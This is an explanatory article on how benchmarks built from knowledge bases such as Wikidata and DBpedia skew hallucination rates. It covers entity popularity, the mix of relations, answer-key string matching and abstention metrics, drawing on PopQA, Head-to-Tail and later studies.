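# How question sets built from knowledge bases bias conclusions about the truthfulness of language models

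## How is a question set made from a knowledge base, and what does it score?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions. Some of its answers are false, and researchers usually call a false answer stated as fact a hallucination. To measure how often this happens, they need many questions with answers they can trust. Writing thousands of these by hand is slow, so many research groups take them from a knowledge base, which is a database of facts in a fixed format. They turn its entries into questions using a few sentence templates, count the wrong answers, and report the result as a measure of how much the model knows or how truthful it is.

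Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is a common choice of knowledge base. In October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. DBpedia, another knowledge base, consists of facts that software has extracted from Wikipedia pages. Both store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). Norway and Oslo are entities, things with their own entries. The relation, which Wikidata calls a "property", is the kind of fact, such as capital, birthplace or founding year. A subject can have several objects under one relation. For example, Marie Curie's occupation may be both physicist and chemist.

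All triples of a relation have the same shape, so a single template, a sentence with a gap, can turn each of them into a question. One such template is "What is the capital of [subject]?" The triple for Norway provides both the word that fills the gap and the answer, Oslo. Nobody has to write the answer key, which lists the answers a test counts as correct, because it comes from the database along with the questions.

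### One triple, from the database to the score

The details matter, so this section follows one triple, (George Rankin, occupation, politician), through the whole process. It comes from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 relations. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the set from Wikidata to learn which facts a model has memorised and which it should look up.

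Someone first had to pick it. Mallen and colleagues went through Wikidata's triples at random but did not keep all they came across. A plain random sample would have consisted mostly of the long tail, the very many entities that people seldom write about, and would have left too few well-known subjects for a comparison. So they measured how often the subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, a large collection of web text, and kept a triple only if

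f > exp(8R − 6)

where f is that frequency and R is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Solving for R gives the chance that a triple gets in, which is (ln f + 6) / 8 for values of f up to about 7.4 and certainty above that. Within that range a tenfold rise in frequency adds about 29 percentage points to the chance. A subject with a frequency of zero has no chance at all, since the right-hand side is always positive. There was also a ceiling: once a relation had 2,000 triples, the team took no more of that kind.

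The rule favours famous subjects, but the question set still includes many obscure ones. In *popqa retrieval top20*, a public copy of PopQA with search results attached, the subjects' Wikipedia pages range from 2 to 15.1 million views a month. George Rankin's page has 142. Mallen and colleagues measure popularity by page views, as a proxy for how often an entity appears in the text a model learned from. They could not count appearances directly because companies such as OpenAI do not release their training text.

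A template then produces the question. The researchers wrote a single template by hand for each of the 16 relations: occupation, place of birth, genre, country, colour, religion, sport, father, mother, author, director, producer, screenwriter, composer, capital, and "capital of". For Rankin, the occupation template gives "What is George Rankin's occupation?"

The answer key contains every object that Wikidata lists for the question's subject and relation, along with each object's alternative names. Wikidata lists one occupation for Rankin, which gives five accepted strings: "politician", "political leader", "political figure", "polit." and "pol". Other questions in the set have between one and 190 accepted strings. According to the *Dataset Card for PopQA* (2022), each row also stores the Wikidata identifiers of the subject, relation and object, and the page views of the subject and object,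 so researchers can sort the results by any of these.

Mallen and colleagues then put the questions to ten models, from small open models with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 received only the question. The open models first received fifteen solved examples, one from each of the other relations, to show the format without including another question about an occupation. The models had no search engine or documents, so the test measured what they could produce from memory.

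The team's script, published as part of *Adaptive Retrieval* (2023), cuts each reply off after 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps the first line, and marks the reply correct if that line contains any accepted string and wrong otherwise. "He was an Australian politician" passes, as it should, but so would "police officer", because "police" contains "pol". "Judge" fails, although the top search result for this question in *popqa retrieval top20* is Sir George Claus Rankin, a British judge in India. "I don't know" also fails, because the script has no separate category for replies that give no answer.

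The score is the average over all the questions. GPT-3 scored 35% correct. The remaining 65% includes any "I don't know" replies as well as false answers, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-3 stated a falsehood.

### Where the method came from

The approach predates PopQA. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test whether a language model could stand in for a database, not whether it was truthful. The largest part of their test, LAMA, takes 41 Wikidata relations with at most 1,000 facts each and turns each fact into a sentence with a missing word, such as "The native language of Mammootty is ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words, and its answer counts as correct if the right word comes first. This only works for single-token answers, so facts with longer answers were excluded. BERT-large, the strongest model they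 tried, put the right word first in 32.3% of the cases in that part. Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a different sentence template for the same relation sometimes gave a better result.

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, used full questions instead of blanks. They built EntityQuestions from 24 Wikidata relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each. They took the triples from T-REx, which pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences, so that every answer would be somewhere in Wikipedia. Each relation needed at least 2,000 triples in T-REx, a clear way of phrasing the question, and more than a handful of possible answers, which ruled out gender.

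EntityQuestions tests whether a search system can find a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer to a question. A neural system trained on real search queries had a suitable passage among its top twenty for only 49.7% of the questions, against 72.0% for an older method that matches keywords. Mallen and colleagues then used the questions to test language models' memory, keeping the 82% whose subject they could match to a single Wikidata entry. Nobody had chosen the 24 relations to test memory, so they may not all suit that purpose.

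*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers far more kinds of fact than any of these, with 423 templates for its 18,171 questions. Half of the questions come from DBpedia and the rest from databases of films, books and academic work. ChatGPT drafted the 393 DBpedia templates, and the researchers corrected them. The set is named for the way it ranks entities by popularity, for instance by the number of votes a film has received, and cuts the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail that each hold a third of the total popularity. In the paper's example of twelve entities, one has a score of 8, one has 4, two have 2 and eight have 1, which makes 24 in all. The head is then the single entity with a score of 8, the torso is the three with scores of 4 or 2, and the tail is the eight with a score of 1.

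Real databases are far more lopsided. In the film database, the head contains 767 titles and the tail more than 7.5 million. Each template still gets the same number of questions from head, torso and tail, so in a template about film titles, a third of the questions concern 0.01% of the titles. This is a sensible way to compare the groups, but the overall average then reflects a mix of questions that matches neither what people ask about nor what the database contains.

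Head-to-Tail changed the grading as well. Its prompt tells the model to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if it does not know, with a question about the capital of an invented country as an example. ChatGPT then receives the question, the accepted answers and the reply, and judges whether the reply is correct. When the researchers checked 840 of the replies, they agreed with ChatGPT's judgment on 98%. Such a grader would presumably not mistake a police officer for a politician, but it still relies on the database's answers.

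The method caught on because it is cheap, can produce as many questions as the database allows, and doesn't require anyone to read the replies. Mallen and colleagues paid $13 to put all of PopQA to two versions of GPT-3, or 46 cents per thousand questions. The labels are probably the biggest attraction for researchers. A question made from a template comes labeled with its relation and entity, whereas real search queries are phrased in so many ways that it is often hard to tell which relation they are about.

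The method is still in use. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models with questions that a program draws afresh from a knowledge base for each run. Each question asks for a short overview of one entity, including three required facts, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of Robin Williams. The stated aim of the benchmark is to give insight into the "truthfulness" of the models. Petroni and colleagues started with a quite different question, how much relational knowledge a model stores, but the basic procedure of sampling an entity and checking the reply against its triples has stayed much the same. Mallen and colleagues were more careful about the scope of their results, describing both of their question sets as synthetic and saying that it is not firmly established how far the findings apply to facts as they naturally occur.

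### What the score counts

Once a model may decline to answer, one number is no longer enough. An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of abstentions. Then

accuracy = C / (C + W + N)

error rate = W / (C + W + N)

conditional hallucination rate = W / (W + N)

The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The conditional hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right and is the share of the rest that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. This measure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test whose 6,000 questions derive from academic and industry sources, not from a knowledge base. The formula above omits the test's category for partly correct answers, which the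 original measure includes in the denominator.

A little algebra connects the three:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

A model can therefore have a high error rate because it fails to answer many questions correctly, because it seldom abstains when it can't, or both. The Head-to-Tail results show how much these two factors can differ. Sun and colleagues report accuracy, errors (including partly wrong answers) and abstentions; the last column is calculated from their figures by division.

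| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% | 28.5% |
| ChatGPT | 20.3% | 14.1% | 65.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 11.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA (33B) | 18.2% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 97.8% |

These models are from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the results still show how much the error rate depends on how often a model answers. ChatGPT and LLaMA get almost the same share of questions right, yet LLaMA gives a wrong answer more than five times as often, nearly all because it always answers. GPT-4 gets more questions right than ChatGPT, but also more wrong. A model that replied "unsure" to every question would have an error rate of zero.

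How often a model abstains also depends on whether it has been told it can. When Sun and colleagues removed the "unsure" option in a check on 150 questions, ChatGPT's error rate rose by 13 percentage points. PopQA never offered that option and does not record abstentions, so the 65% of questions that GPT-3 missed may include some it declined to answer. That figure would be an upper limit on GPT-3's error rate if PopQA's answer key were perfect and its string matching never accepted a wrong reply.

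"Hallucination rate" has no settled meaning in the literature. *HalluScore* (2026) divides by all responses, which makes it an error rate in the sense used here. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well medical assistants remember their patients, divides by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. For hallucinations about the entity as a whole, Robertson and colleagues divide by the responses in which the model attempted an answer. With the wrong answers in GPT-4's row of the table, these three denominators give rates of 19.7%, 28.5% and 38.9% respectively. Readers therefore need to check the denominators before comparing published hallucination rates.

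None of these figures quite measures truthfulness, and they are even further from measuring honesty. Accuracy is agreement with an answer key. Truthfulness is whether what a model says is true, so an abstention lowers accuracy without adding a falsehood. Honesty is whether what a model says matches what it internally represents as true, including its uncertainty. A model that repeats a wrong birthplace it learned from its training text is untruthful but may be honest. A model that guesses blindly in a confident tone and happens to be right has said something true but misled the reader about how much it knew.

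Each of these rates depends on the model and on four choices that the makers of a question set make before any model is tested: the entities, the relations, the wording and the answer key. If Mallen and colleagues had not used their frequency rule in choosing entities, PopQA would have held many more subjects like George Rankin, and GPT-3 would very likely have scored below 35%. The choice of relations matters because it is easier to guess which country a town is in than who wrote a screenplay. Wording made a difference to some of the relations in LAMA. With an answer key that allowed for both George Rankins, "judge" would have counted as correct.

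## How far does the popularity of the entities set the error rate?

A language model learns a fact from texts that state it, and some facts appear in far more texts than others. Many documents name Oslo as the capital of Norway, but very few are likely to mention what George Rankin did for a living. For most facts in a knowledge base, reasoning can't make up for the missing texts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives founding years as an example. A model may be able to work out that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, but choosing among those roughly 500 years takes about nine bits of information, the equivalent of nine yes-or-no answers. A model that didn't store those bits during training has to guess.

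Models also have limited capacity, which experiments cited by Li put at roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In Li's account, each model stores the facts that its training text mentions more often than some cutoff and misses the rarer ones. A larger model has a lower cutoff, so it stores rarer facts. Real cutoffs are surely less sharp, but the account explains why errors are concentrated among obscure entities.

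A knowledge base gives Norway one entry and a film that nobody has reviewed one entry too, so a random sample comes mostly from the long tail. In the databases behind Head-to-Tail, the tail holds between 82% and 99.9% of the entities. The effect on a test's result is a matter of weighting. With three popularity groups,

error rate = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

where p is the share of the questions that falls in a group and e is the model's error rate in that group. Whoever builds the test decides the three shares, and changing them can change the result a great deal without any change in the model.

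### What PopQA and Head-to-Tail found

*When Not to Trust Language Models* measured the effect in 2022, on models that are now several generations old. GPT-3 correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects and 35% of the whole set, which implies about 41% on the other 10,000. GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters got 16% of the least popular questions right and 25% of the whole set, which implies about 29% on the rest. GPT-3's advantage was therefore mostly on better-known subjects, where it led by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points on the least popular ones.

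Mallen and colleagues also computed the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. They computed it separately for each relation because a single figure for the whole set would mix the effect of fame with the effect of the kind of fact. Questions about capitals, for instance, tend to have well-known places as subjects and may be easy for other reasons too.

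The correlation between page views and correct answers was roughly 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. Squaring these figures shows that page views account for about 16% and 1% of the variation in right and wrong answers. The low figure for the small model may only mean that it knew little about any entity, popular or not. Popularity clearly helps to predict which questions GPT-3 will miss, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. On questions about which country a place is in, no model showed a trend with popularity, probably because the country can be guessed from the place's name.

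Head-to-Tail allows a closer look because it records abstentions. Sun and colleagues reported averages such as GPT-4's 31% correct, which the table breaks down by popularity group. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Accuracy (head / torso / tail) | Error rate (head / torso / tail) | Conditional hallucination rate (head / torso / tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.3% / 33.4% / 19.0% | 23.3% / 19.7% / 15.9% | 39% / 30% / 20% |
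| ChatGPT | 29.4% / 21.9% / 9.5% | 17.2% / 14.6% / 10.5% | 24% / 19% / 12% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 16.2% / 13.2% / 6.1% | 30.3% / 33.0% / 38.6% | 36% / 38% / 41% |
| LLaMA (33B) | 26.0% / 19.8% / 8.8% | 72.8% / 78.7% / 88.6% | 98% / 98% / 97% |

All four models get fewer questions right as the entities become more obscure. The error rate rises for the two Llama models but falls for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, because they reply "unsure" much more often when the entity is obscure. GPT-4 abstained on 36% of the head questions and 65% of the tail questions. A researcher who counted only wrong answers would conclude that GPT-4 is more reliable on obscure entities than on famous ones, which is true in the narrow sense that it stated fewer falsehoods about them.

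The film questions show how much the sampling matters. GPT-4 got 59.3% right in the head, 55.0% in the torso and 10.9% in the tail. With a third of the questions from each group, its overall score was 41.7%. If Sun and colleagues had drawn films and film people uniformly from the database, nearly all the questions would have come from the tail, and GPT-4 would have scored 11% or 12%. LLaMA's error rate would have risen from 70% to 89%, while GPT-4's would have stayed at about 15% because it was nearly the same in all three groups.

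The shift is smaller for the DBpedia questions, where uniform sampling would lower GPT-4's accuracy from 37% to 29%. The gap between head and tail is narrower there, and the tail holds 83% of the entities instead of nearly all of them.

Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 was right only 46% of the time. It also did better on the tail of DBpedia (27.3%) than on the head of the book database (22.8%), so the kind of fact must also matter a good deal.

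### What has changed with newer models

Li's test estimates how many parameters a closed model has from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. It covers models released up to mid-2026. Of the 1,400 questions, Li took 557 from Wikidata, had GPT-5 write 401, and added 97 by hand or from other sources. The remaining 345 ask about computer scientists, and a full score on each of these requires the person's field plus one paper, system, institution or co-author.

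Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six "landmark" models of increasing size answered them correctly. The smallest has half a billion parameters, and the strongest is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tier 3, for example, contains questions that the third landmark answered correctly but the second did not. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which Li took to mean that their answers were probably ambiguous. A later check removed another 89 questions, mostly because the name in the question fitted more than one person or thing. Li then tested 201 models on the remaining 1,311 questions.

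Since the tiers come from models' own answers, accuracy is bound to fall from one tier to the next, so the fall is not evidence about popularity. The results do show how accurately models now answer long-tail questions. Averaged over the tiers, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The top model in Li's ranking, GPT-5.5 Pro, reaches 83.4%. On tier 6, GPT-5.5 gets 67.4% right, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, gets 16.5% without extended reasoning and 46.4% with it. Mallen and colleagues had expected that larger models of any practical size would not get far into the long tail. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, although the comparison is loose because the questions are different. On tier 7, the best models still get only about a quarter of the questions right.

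Models still differ widely in how they respond to questions they can't answer. On tiers 5 to 7, GPT-4.1 had a conditional hallucination rate of 98% to 99%, so it almost never declined to answer such questions. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%, and the small versions of GPT-5 were at 3% to 4%.

These differences affect the error rate much more in a test full of obscure entities, because the conditional rate then applies to many more of the questions. Suppose two models have conditional rates of 98% and 11%. If both get 90% of a set of easy questions right, their error rates are 9.8% and 1.1%. If both get 10% of a set of obscure questions right, their error rates are 88% and 10%. The more obscure the entities, the closer the error rate comes to measuring only how willing a model is to guess. A researcher may want to measure that, but it differs from how much the model knows. Uniform sampling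 from a knowledge base pushes a test towards measuring willingness to guess, even if nobody intended it.

### Popularity is several different measures

These studies measure popularity in different ways. PopQA uses page views. Sun and colleagues used whatever each database offered: votes for films, ratings for books, citations for articles, number of published works for some of the academics, and, for DBpedia, the number of triples that contain the entity. They observed that counts of public attention, such as votes, are more skewed than counts of recorded facts. Part of the difference between the film and DBpedia results may therefore come from how popularity was measured. None of these measures counts how often a model's training text states the fact in question, which is what researchers would ideally know.

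Li compared two common proxies for popularity by how well they predict recognition, meaning how widely models answer a question correctly. For the 557 Wikidata questions, the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity correlated with recognition at 0.50. Page views on the English Wikipedia did better, at 0.77, but Li had them for only 78 of the questions. When Li put both measures into one regression, the coefficient for language editions dropped to −0.003, so the number of editions added practically nothing once page views were known. Li's explanation is that editions measure how widely the world's languages cover an entity, while page views track how much people write about it in English, which is closer to the text the models were trained on.

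Page views are probably the better proxy for popularity. If the 78 questions were a random sample, the uncertainty range would be about 0.67 to 0.85 for the page-view correlation of 0.77 and about 0.44 to 0.56 for the correlation of 0.50, so the ranges don't overlap. But the 78 may not be typical of the rest, and a page-view correlation for all 557 questions would be more convincing.

Citation count is the obvious proxy for popularity among the computer scientists, and its rank correlation with recognition was 0.575. Citations and the h-index (another measure of citation impact) together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations in Li's source but whose name is associated with FlashAttention, a widely used piece of software. Only 18% of models recognised Dan Suciu, who has about 24,000 citations. In some other cases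 the citation count was wrong, because the database had credited a computer scientist with the work of a chemist or physician of the same name.

Li concludes that the error rate depends on what he calls effective mention frequency, the number of training documents that state the specific fact, in a form the model can retrieve, under the name the question uses. This is plausible and fits the cases above, though Li did not observe that frequency directly. It would also explain why an entity's fame helps with some facts more than others. For example, articles about a famous bridge all repeat its name, but few give the year it opened.

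Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide another check on the proxies in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, a study of what happens when developers update a model's knowledge. They built a network of about 433,000 facts and called an entity popular if many of those facts had it as their object. The United States scores highest because so many people, companies and places have it as their country. To find out whether this score reflects popularity in the outside world, they compared it, for 35,868 entities, with how often the entity's name appears in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles and with how many page views its own article had in 2024.

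The three measures agreed only loosely. On logarithmic scales, the network measure had a correlation of 0.41 with mentions in the text and 0.26 with page views. The two outside measures, page views and mentions, had a correlation of 0.34. Counting errors may explain some of the disagreement. For instance, the sports broadcaster ESPN has at least 15 facts pointing to it but was counted only once in the sampled articles, which seems far too low for a name that so many sports articles use. The comparison also leaves out every entity with a count of zero on any measure, so it doesn't cover the most obscure ones.

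Two tests of "popular" entities may cover rather different sets of entities if they measure popularity differently. A finding that holds across different measures of popularity therefore deserves more trust than one that depends on page views alone. Accuracy falls from famous to obscure entities whether popularity is measured by page views, votes, citations or counts of triples, though the exact size of the fall differs between measures.

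### When the popular answer is the wrong one

The network of Zhang and colleagues uses the popularity of the answer, whereas PopQA and Head-to-Tail use the popularity of the subject, the entity that the question names. The distinction matters because a model may readily give a famous answer even when it's wrong. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods. Palahniuk wrote a much better-known novel with the same title.

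Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this effect with multiple-choice questions. They took 12,210 questions from four existing sets, more than three quarters of them from EntityQuestions. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers used Wikipedia page views to score the popularity of each answer. They then made six versions of each question, with the same correct answer but different wrong options. The baseline version has three wrong options picked at random. In the "popular trap", all three are more popular than the correct answer, and in the "reverse control", all three are less popular. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on these questions.

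Page views seem to have been a reasonable proxy for popularity. Abdallah and colleagues compared them with the probability each model assigned to an entity's name without any question around it. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.85 for the largest.

The paper's most striking number is a correlation of −0.89 between whether the model chose correctly and how popular its chosen option was. This was measured "under adversarial conditions", meaning the popular trap, and is for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on questions from the MuSiQue set. The average for all 22 models on those questions was −0.86.

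The design of the questions accounts for much of this apparently strong evidence that fame leads models astray. The correct answer is always the least popular of the four options, so every error lands on a more popular one. Even a program that picked letters at random would produce a clearly negative correlation. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that 99.8% of the errors in one of the analyses fell on an option more popular than the correct answer.

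Accuracy is a better guide, and on average it hardly changed. The 22 models got 42.5% right in the baseline, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse control. If famous wrong options had misled the models on balance, accuracy should have been lowest in the popular trap.

Abdallah and colleagues argue that the effect is real because about 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions the same model got right in the reverse control. That is 16.4% of all questions, averaged over the four sets. But accuracy is almost the same in the two versions, and the figures imply that another 16.9% of questions went from right in the trap to wrong in the reverse control. Changing the wrong options therefore changed many individual answers, but the popular options didn't cause more errors overall. One reason may be, as Abdallah and colleagues suggest, that some famous options have so little to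 do with the question that they are easy to rule out.

The better evidence for their claim comes from a smaller test of stronger models on the 874 MuSiQue questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67.3% right when the wrong options were obscure and 58.7% when they were famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.6% and 55.4%. A drop of about nine points is too large to be chance with that many questions. It is unclear why famous wrong options lowered these models' accuracy when, on average, they did not lower that of the smaller models.

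PopQA and Head-to-Tail don't show the model any options, so the nine points don't apply to them directly, but the pull toward famous answers could still affect them. Correct answers in EntityQuestions are mostly obscure, with a median popularity of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that guess famous entities will make more errors on a question set where the right answer is seldom the famous one than on a set where it often is.

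Zhang and colleagues trained models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and then checked connected facts that the models had previously got right. All four models went wrong more often on facts with popular answers than on facts with rare ones. The study measured damage from later training, and it did not separate an answer's popularity from the kind of fact it belongs to. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's knowledge of popular facts is always more secure.

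### An exception: medical codes

Frequency made almost no difference to the error rate in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026). Born, Kambhatla and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 hospital discharge summaries and asked for the SNOMED CT code of each medical phrase. SNOMED CT is a vocabulary that assigns a number to every clinical concept. When the phrases were already marked in the text, between 14% and 19% of the codes the models gave did not exist in the current US release.

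To test whether rarer concepts led to more invented codes, Born and colleagues used software to count how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of invented codes was −0.04, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself made no detectable difference. In fact, many of the phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV and RDW.

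This result doesn't contradict the findings above, because it concerns a different frequency. Doctors write "MCV" in their notes, not the SNOMED CT code for it. A concept can therefore appear in thousands of summaries while the *pairing* of concept and code, which is the fact the model needs, hardly appears in its training text. In Li's terms, the effective mention frequency may be low for common and rare concepts alike. Born and colleagues also found that models invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09, and they suggest that the codes of general concepts are more common in training text.

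The form of the answer also affects the error rate. A model that has only partly learned a name may still produce something a grader accepts, but a code with one wrong digit is wrong. SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit calculated from the digits before it. In most of the test conditions, more than 99% of the malformed codes failed that check, so the models had evidently learned what the codes look like but not the codes themselves.

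Finally, the correlation covers only some of the errors. Born and colleagues counted a code as hallucinated only if it did not exist, so the correlation leaves out real codes given for the wrong concept. In PopQA, by contrast, naming a real but wrong person counts as an error. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong code for 55% of the phrases, but only 14% of its codes were invented. Across the three models, invented codes made up between a fifth and a third of all errors. The models may well have chosen real but wrong codes more often for rare concepts, and the correlation of −0.04 can't rule that out.

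## Why are some kinds of fact missed more often than others?

The relation a question asks about can change a model's score as much as the fame of the question's subject does. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) give figures for all 16 relations in PopQA in their paper on CASAL, a method for training models to decline questions they can't answer. To find out what a model already knew, they asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each question ten times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the ten replies can differ. They called a question "known" if at least seven replies contained a correct answer and "unknown" if at least seven did not. About 5% of the questions fell in between, and these count only towards the totals. Dividing their counts gives the last column.

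| Relation | Questions | Known | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 645 | 508 | 78.8% |
| Colour | 34 | 26 | 76.5% |
| Country | 838 | 499 | 59.5% |
| Capital of | 363 | 214 | 59.0% |
| Father | 570 | 165 | 28.9% |
| Sport | 547 | 136 | 24.9% |
| Mother | 187 | 46 | 24.6% |
| Author | 1,514 | 350 | 23.1% |
| Religion | 338 | 71 | 21.0% |
| Genre | 1,619 | 340 | 21.0% |
| Director | 1,999 | 397 | 19.9% |
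| Composer | 978 | 191 | 19.5% |
| Screenwriter | 1,999 | 337 | 16.9% |
| Occupation | 532 | 82 | 15.4% |
| Producer | 1,520 | 170 | 11.2% |
| Place of birth | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| All | 14,267 | 3,565 | 25.0% |

Suppose a researcher built a test from the top and bottom rows only. With 90% capitals and 10% birthplaces, the share of questions Llama knows would be

0.9 × 78.8% + 0.1 × 5.7% ≈ 71%

With 10% capitals and 90% birthplaces, the figure would be about 13%. The model and everything it has stored are the same in both cases.

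Nobody chose PopQA's mix of questions for its balance. Six relations (director, screenwriter, producer, author, composer and genre) supply 67% of the questions, mostly about films, books and music. Llama answered 19% of these correctly and 38% of the rest. Director and screenwriter questions would make up even more of the set if Mallen and colleagues had not capped each relation at 2,000. Giving all 16 relations equal weight, as Petroni and colleagues did when averaging their LAMA results, would raise Llama's overall score from 25% to 32%. That isn't obviously fairer, since the 34 questions about colours would then count as much as the 1,999 about directors.

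The gap between capitals and birthplaces reflects the subjects of the questions as well as the relation. Capital questions are about countries and regions, many of them well known, while birthplace questions are about people, many of them obscure. The counts don't separate these two influences, so they don't show that capitals as such are 14 times easier for Llama.

Large differences between relations also occur in models other than Llama-3.1-8B and in languages other than English. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On direct questions in Japanese, the models got 69% to 94% of native languages right, 57% to 89% of manufacturers and 26% to 75% of capitals. All nine did better on native languages and manufacturers than on capitals, so the ranking of relations by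 accuracy can change from one question set to another.

### How often text states the fact

Models miss some kinds of fact more often partly because text about an entity states those facts far less often than others. PopQA's questions about film directors, screenwriters and producers allow a fairly clean comparison, since their subjects are similar and the answer is always a name that would be hard to guess, although the three sets don't cover the same films. Llama correctly answered 20% of the questions about directors, 17% of those about screenwriters and only 11% of those about producers. Reviews nearly always name the director and often leave out the producer, which would explain the order.

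In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li found a similar pattern by comparing questions about an entity's name with questions about its founding date. The table sorts the entities by how many Wikipedia language editions cover them. Recognition again measures how widely the tested models answer correctly.

| Language editions | Questions | Recognition of names | Recognition of years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
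| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 points |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 points |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 points |

For obscure entities, the models do almost as badly on names as on years, but for prominent ones they do much better on names. Li's explanation is that fame multiplies mentions of an entity's name much more than mentions of its founding year.

This is plausible, but the last row is weak evidence for the size of the effect because it has only 39 questions, divided between names and years. Recognition of years is also lower in that row than in the one above, whereas under Li's explanation it should rise slowly. A few unusually hard questions about years could have produced much of the 25-point gap.

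Li also checked on which types of entity the models did better or worse than the number of language editions would predict. For founding years, journals were 20 percentage points above the prediction and universities 12. Museums were 10 points below, sports clubs 14, bridges 22, and towns and other places 31. Li points out that every citation of an article names the journal and gives a year, while a town's founding date usually appears once, in the history section of its Wikipedia page. All the other text about the town covers subjects such as weather, sport and transport.

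The year in a citation is when the article appeared, not when the journal was founded, so the explanation works only if models infer the founding year. Citations usually give a volume number too, and a model might infer from "volume 12, 1959" that the journal began in about 1948. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do this.

Journals' *names* were also about 20 points easier than predicted, and museums' names were 12 points harder, almost the same deviations as for their founding years. If the results depended mainly on how often the founding year appears in text, names and years should have deviated differently. The similarity suggests that at least some of the effect comes from the type of entity rather than the relation. The number of language editions may understate how often journals appear in English text and overstate it for museums and towns.

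Even within a single relation, such as founding year, some answers are easier than others. Entities founded between 1900 and 1950 had an average recognition of 40%, compared with 25% for those founded before 1800 and 26% for those founded since 2000. Li suggests that the older entities left fewer digital records and that little has yet been written about the newer ones. A set of founding-year questions can therefore be harder just because it contains more new universities.

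All this evidence is observational. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by controlling the training text. The researchers taught a small language model facts from five relations (capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years), with 200 target facts in each and the same amount of training on each. The model got between 98% and 99.5% right in every relation when asked to complete the kind of sentence it had been trained on, so birth years were no harder to store than capitals.

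This supports the view that exposure, rather than the kind of fact, causes most of the gaps in what models store. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some relations might still need fewer repetitions than others, and scores this close to 100% would not reveal the difference. When the researchers asked in a format that the training text had not used, the model did produce birth years much more readily than the other answers.

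### How easily the answer can be guessed

A model can also be right without having stored the fact at all. Let k be the share of a relation's questions for which the model has the fact, and let g be the chance that a guess is right on the others. A model that always guesses when it doesn't know then scores

accuracy = k + (1 − k)g

Suppose a model has stored 20% of the facts in each of two relations and guesses the rest. If half its guesses are right in one relation and 1% in the other, it scores 60% and 21%. It knows the same share of facts in both relations, but it appears to know about three times as much about the first. It also appears more truthful there, because its error rate is 40% instead of 79%.

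*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025), a study of facts that models store but fail to express, sorts the 24 relations in EntityQuestions by how easily their answers can be guessed. It classes a relation as easy to guess if it has few possible answers and the same answer fits many subjects. There are only about 200 possible capitals, but billions of possible spouses. Seven relations are classed as easy, including capital, country, occupation and genre of music. The other 17, including birthplace, author and spouse, are classed as hard.

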